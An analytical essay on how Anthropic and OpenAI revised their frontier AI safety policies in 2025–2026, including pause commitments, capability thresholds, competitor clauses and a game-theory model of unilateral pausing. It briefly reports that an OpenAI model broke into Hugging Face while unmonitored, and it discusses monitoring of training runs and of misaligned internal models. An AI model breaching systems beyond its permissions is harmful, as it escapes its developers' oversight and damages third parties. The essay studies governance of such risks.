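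The value of the Roadmap depends on its goals. Some are demanding, such as finding jailbreaks in Anthropic's own systems better than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme can. Anthropic announced that by 2 April it had met two other goals, which were to launch some ambitious security research projects and to finish an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. These goals were easier to meet than a goal for the results would have been, because a company can start a project or write a report without becoming any safer. Anthropic did replace the goal of launching projects with more detailed goals for them.

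### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months. Version 3.1, on 2 April, clarified that a model meets the automated-research threshold only if it doubles the pace of progress. Doubling researchers' productivity may not do that, because researchers may still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic also stated that it was free to pause when no rule required it, which it did in November.

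Version 3.2, of 29 April, strengthened oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

Version 3.3, on 26 May, lowered the damage required to cross the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons but raised the capability required. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist. A model that gave such a team valuable advice without being able to replace the specialist might have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one.

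Anthropic made five changes in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July:

- The automated-research threshold no longer covers cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep the overall pace of progress steady.
- At least 200 employees must see the complete Risk Report. Previously, all staff with regular clearance had to. They still get a version with few redactions.
- A report can describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication.
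- Anthropic must disclose every redaction in the public version.
- Several outside reviewers can share the work, provided that between them they see every section.

The smaller readership matters because staff can object if the public version of a report is misleading. Anthropic's reason is that a growing company needs to limit who sees its most sensitive information. That is a normal reason, and 200 readers should still be enough for someone to notice a serious omission.

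Anthropic had published no later version by 2 December 2026.

The changes to the automated-research threshold deserve more suspicion. Anthropic redefined the threshold in versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4, and each time made it harder to cross on at least one reasonable reading. By August, Anthropic's private estimate of the speed-up from AI was just below the factor of two that the threshold requires. The company writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", which is probably true of any attempt to measure the effect of AI on AI progress. But it would have made much the same changes if it had simply wanted to stay below the threshold.

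### Anthropic's reasons and the charge of a broken promise

Anthropic's main stated reason for version 3.0 is its fear that pausing alone would leave the least careful developers to set the pace. This is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back but each loses by holding back alone.

Its second reason is that tests had not produced clear warnings. Anthropic had hoped to persuade governments and competitors to act by showing them that a model had crossed a threshold. But it could no longer tell clearly from quick biology tests whether the risk was low or high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished.

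Anthropic also thought that the US government had turned against regulation and that some of the requirements in Anthropic's own policy were impossible for one company to meet. RAND, a research organisation, ranks the security of model weights on a five-level scale and considers the highest level "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but said this would undermine the policy's purpose.

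Williams and Freund report another reason for removing the pause requirement, which is that it gave Anthropic a motive to conclude that its models had not crossed a threshold that could force a pause. Removing it makes it easier for the company to be honest about the danger. This is a good argument, but it applies to every rule with consequences. A speed limit also gives drivers a reason to misreport their speed, and the usual solution is to have someone else measure it.

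Anthropic's account of what worked under its old policy also supports its critics. The company says the policy pushed it to build the weapons classifiers, because it needed them before it could launch a more dangerous model. Missing a Roadmap goal doesn't block a launch, so the Roadmap may not put the same pressure on the company's engineers.

Critics mainly accuse Anthropic of breaking its word. According to GovAI, some people complained that the company had made the pause seem more binding than it was and had not corrected that impression. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, said the old text contained "implied" commitments to pause, and others replied that the commitments had been stronger than that.

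Anthropic withdrew the promise openly before any model had required a pause, so it did not strictly break it. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops while reckless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". But a promise to pause is useful mainly because people can rely on it in advance. Someone who joined or supported the company because of the promise had good reason to feel misled, even if they had missed a footnote.

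Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the competitor clause to avoid pausing, which would tempt it to understate the risk its own model added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer more transparency. They prefer the last, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They also think Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for the release of very capable models. They say it should campaign harder for regulation if it really believes that only collective action will work.

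Their verdict is reasonable, but Anthropic could also have kept a promise to pause for a short, fixed period while it made its case to governments and competitors. In November 2026 it postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, though no rule required it to, which suggests that such a promise was feasible in February.

### When pausing alone loses

A simple game shows what the collective-action argument depends on. Two developers, A and B, are each about to build a model, but neither has finished the safeguards for it. Each can wait or continue. For either developer, being ahead is worth 6 points, being level 3 and being behind 0. Each developer that continues also creates a danger that takes 2 points from each of them.

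| | B waits | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: −2, B: 4 |
| **A continues** | A: 4, B: −2 | A: −1, B: −1 |

For example, if A waits while B continues, A gets 0 for being behind and loses 2 because of the danger B creates. If both continue, each gets 3 for being level and loses 4.

A scores one point higher by continuing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore continue and score −1, although each would have scored 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If A pauses alone, its score falls from −1 to −2, because it gives up 3 points of competitive position to avoid 2 points of danger.

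The answer changes if the danger is greater. If each developer that continues takes 4 points from each company, A gets −4 by waiting alone and −5 by continuing alongside B, so A should wait even if B never does. Pausing alone therefore leaves a company worse off only if it values its position more than avoiding the danger its own model adds. A company that sincerely believes its next model could cause a catastrophe should find it hard to value its position that highly.

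Anthropic makes a stronger claim, that pausing alone could make the whole world less safe. The game as it stands does not support this. When A waits, only one developer creates danger instead of two, so the danger to everyone else falls from 4 points to 2. For the danger to rise, B would have to create more than 4 points by itself, over twice as much as when A competes with it. This could happen if B relied on A's safety research, or if A's example was keeping B careful. Anthropic relies on an effect of this kind, but its policy does not estimate the effect's size. Much of the disagreement between the company and its critics is about how large the effect is.

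### When a conditional promise works

Now suppose A publicly promises to wait if B waits and to continue if B continues. B can no longer continue while A waits. B gets 3 if both wait and −1 if both continue, so it waits. If B refuses to wait, A is no worse off for having promised, because it would have continued anyway.

This works only if A can see what B is doing. B might announce a pause and continue in secret. It would get 4 if A did not notice, and −1 if A noticed and resumed its own work. If p is the chance that A notices, continuing in secret is worth 4(1 − p) − p, or 4 − 5p, on average. Waiting honestly is worth 3, so B does better by being honest if p is above 20%.

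A needs a higher chance of noticing when being ahead is worth more. If being ahead were worth 9 points instead of 6, continuing in secret would be worth 7 − 8p, and A would need more than a 50% chance of noticing. A also has to notice quickly. If B plans a six-week pause and A needs two months to discover cheating, B can get ahead before A responds.

A developer whose promise depends on what a competitor does needs to know whether the competitor has a comparable model, whether it has really stopped work on that model and, if the promise depends on safeguards, whether the competitor's safeguards work. Anyone can test a product that the competitor sells, but other developers normally can't see its unreleased models, training runs or internal monitoring. Anthropic may therefore seldom be able to tell whether its promises about competitors apply.

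The game also shows the effect of Anthropic reversing its default. The old policy, with its footnote, roughly amounted to "wait unless B continues", and the new one is closer to "continue unless B waits". Both rules lead A to do the same thing if A can see that B has already made a firm choice. If A can't tell, it waits under the old rule and continues under the new one. If both developers follow the old rule, they can both wait indefinitely. If both follow the new rule, they can both continue, each correctly pointing out that the other has not stopped.

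A promise that depends on every competitor becomes weaker as the number of competitors grows. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safeguards only if all those with highly capable models can make a strong argument that they are safe, so a single competitor that couldn't would release Anthropic from the promise. If there were five such competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of being able to make that argument, the chance that all five could would be only 33% (0.8^5).

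According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, OpenAI now makes a similar argument, that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground and that each developer could decide more easily if it knew what rules its rivals had to follow. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for developers to act collectively, with governments changing their incentives and helping to monitor and coordinate them. This is roughly what the game requires. But as *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026) points out, OpenAI's later proposal leaves open who would verify that a developer can spot risky behaviour. Embedded evaluators could do this, provided their agreements let them tell a competitor, or someone the competitor trusts, whether a pause is real.

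### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its framework in December 2023. Fortune reported that the framework originally barred the company from releasing models above a "medium risk". This limit applied to the risk that remained after OpenAI had added safeguards, so the company could already release a very capable model if its safeguards were good enough. Unlike the later version, the original required those safeguards to bring the risk down to a named level.

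The April 2025 version instead requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This requirement applies before release for a model rated High, and also during development for one rated Critical. Both versions rely on OpenAI's judgement, but under the older wording outsiders had a rating they could dispute.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address it through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. A year later, harmful manipulation reappeared as one of the four areas in OpenAI's separate document on how it meets California's law and the EU Code of Practice. A company that drops a category from one set of commitments may therefore still have to cover it in another.

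The revision introduced a competitor clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI must first do four things:

1. Confirm rigorously that the risks in the world have changed.
2. Say publicly that it is making an adjustment.
3. Judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
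4. Keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The public announcement is the best of these conditions, because it prevents OpenAI from quietly lowering its standards. The last condition is weaker than it sounds, because if OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 on a ten-point scale and a reckless competitor's rate 2, OpenAI could lower its own to 3 and still be more protective than the competitor. The third condition should prevent a drop that large, but if a competitor has already given criminals a dangerous tool, a second one can easily seem to add little risk, so the least careful developer effectively decides how careful the others have to be.

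In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows developers' safety policies, found the revised structure more sensible and liked the new attention to misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally. But he thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. His criticism anticipated the problem with Astra in 2026, when only OpenAI could say whether its safeguards were sufficient.

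### The rewrite that OpenAI has not published

OpenAI announced a further rewrite of its framework on 18 August 2026, eleven days after it said that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It wrote that it "will evolve" the framework to cover safeguards in training as well as deployment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

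So far, the changes OpenAI has described make its rules stricter. It used to focus monitoring on internal deployments and the largest reinforcement learning runs. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

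OpenAI had apparently not published the new framework by early December. On 28 September, it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". Its *Safety* news page lists an updated Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, among the posts from 7 October to 9 November, but no new Preparedness Framework. A post on 18 November described safeguards for each stage of a model's life but did not replace the 2025 version.

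As a result, some of OpenAI's strictest practices are not in its Preparedness Framework. If the company decided that monitoring was too expensive, it could reduce it without revising the framework. Outsiders could still quote the August post, but the post only describes current practice, which OpenAI could abandon more easily than a rule.

It is also unclear who is responsible for the existing rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), but OpenAI says the team still exists.

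### Five tests for a fair revision

Outsiders can rarely prove why a company changed a rule, but they can examine how it did so.

| Test | Anthropic's version 3.0 | OpenAI's 2025 revision | OpenAI's 2026 rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company give notice? | No, it published the text on the day it took effect | Nearly ten weeks' notice of a revision, but no text | Yes, but no text after more than three months |
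| Did it give reasons? | Yes, in detail, including what had failed | Yes, more briefly | Yes, the break-in and Astra |
| Was a release or other use pending? | Internal use of Mythos Preview began the same day | OpenAI launched o3 the next day | Astra was awaiting release |
| Did outsiders have to approve it? | No | No | No, though OpenAI plans to involve outside organisations |
| Did it keep its current safeguards? | Yes, but it weakened promises about future ones | Mostly, but persuasion left the framework | Yes, and it added more |

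Notice and outside review matter mainly when a company loosens a rule, because a draft gives staff and critics a chance to object before the change takes effect. By contrast, nobody would have gained if OpenAI had waited for a public consultation before monitoring Astra. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would refine its thresholds and safeguards later that year. This was more warning than Anthropic gave a year later, but it didn't indicate that a competitor clause was coming.

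Anthropic did best at explaining its reasons. It admitted that parts of its original plan had failed and explained an unpopular decision at length. But a company with good writers can make almost any change sound justified, so this test should count for less than the timing.

The timing of version 3.0 was poor. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the first automated-research threshold, although it had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. Crossing it would have required the company to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped that requirement. Anthropic's staff began using the more capable Mythos Preview the same day.

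Anthropic has a partial defence. It had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. The new Risk Reports cover much of the same material, so changing the threshold saved the company little work. That makes it less likely that Anthropic made the change to avoid the duty. However, it could have removed most of the doubt by applying the old threshold to any model it had already trained.

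OpenAI's old rule would probably also have allowed the release of o3 in 2025, because OpenAI rated the model below High, so the timing of the rule change was not as bad as it looks. OpenAI did better in 2026 by rating Astra Critical under the existing framework instead of waiting for a new one that might have been more convenient.

Neither company gives outsiders much of a role in reviewing changes to its framework. Anthropic's board had to approve version 3.0, but the Trust only had a right to be consulted. OpenAI's embedded assessors are examining its models, safeguards and monitoring, but their agreements do not give them a vote on the framework. A company could let such assessors publish an opinion on a draft before its board decides. This would delay the decision by a few weeks, and the company would still make it.

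Both companies could also promise that any looser rule will apply only to models whose training starts after they publish it. They could still correct mistakes, but they could not rewrite a rule to release a model they had already built. OpenAI could make this promise in the framework it is now writing. If it instead publishes the framework on the day it launches a model that the 2025 version would have held back, its August announcement will have given little useful notice.
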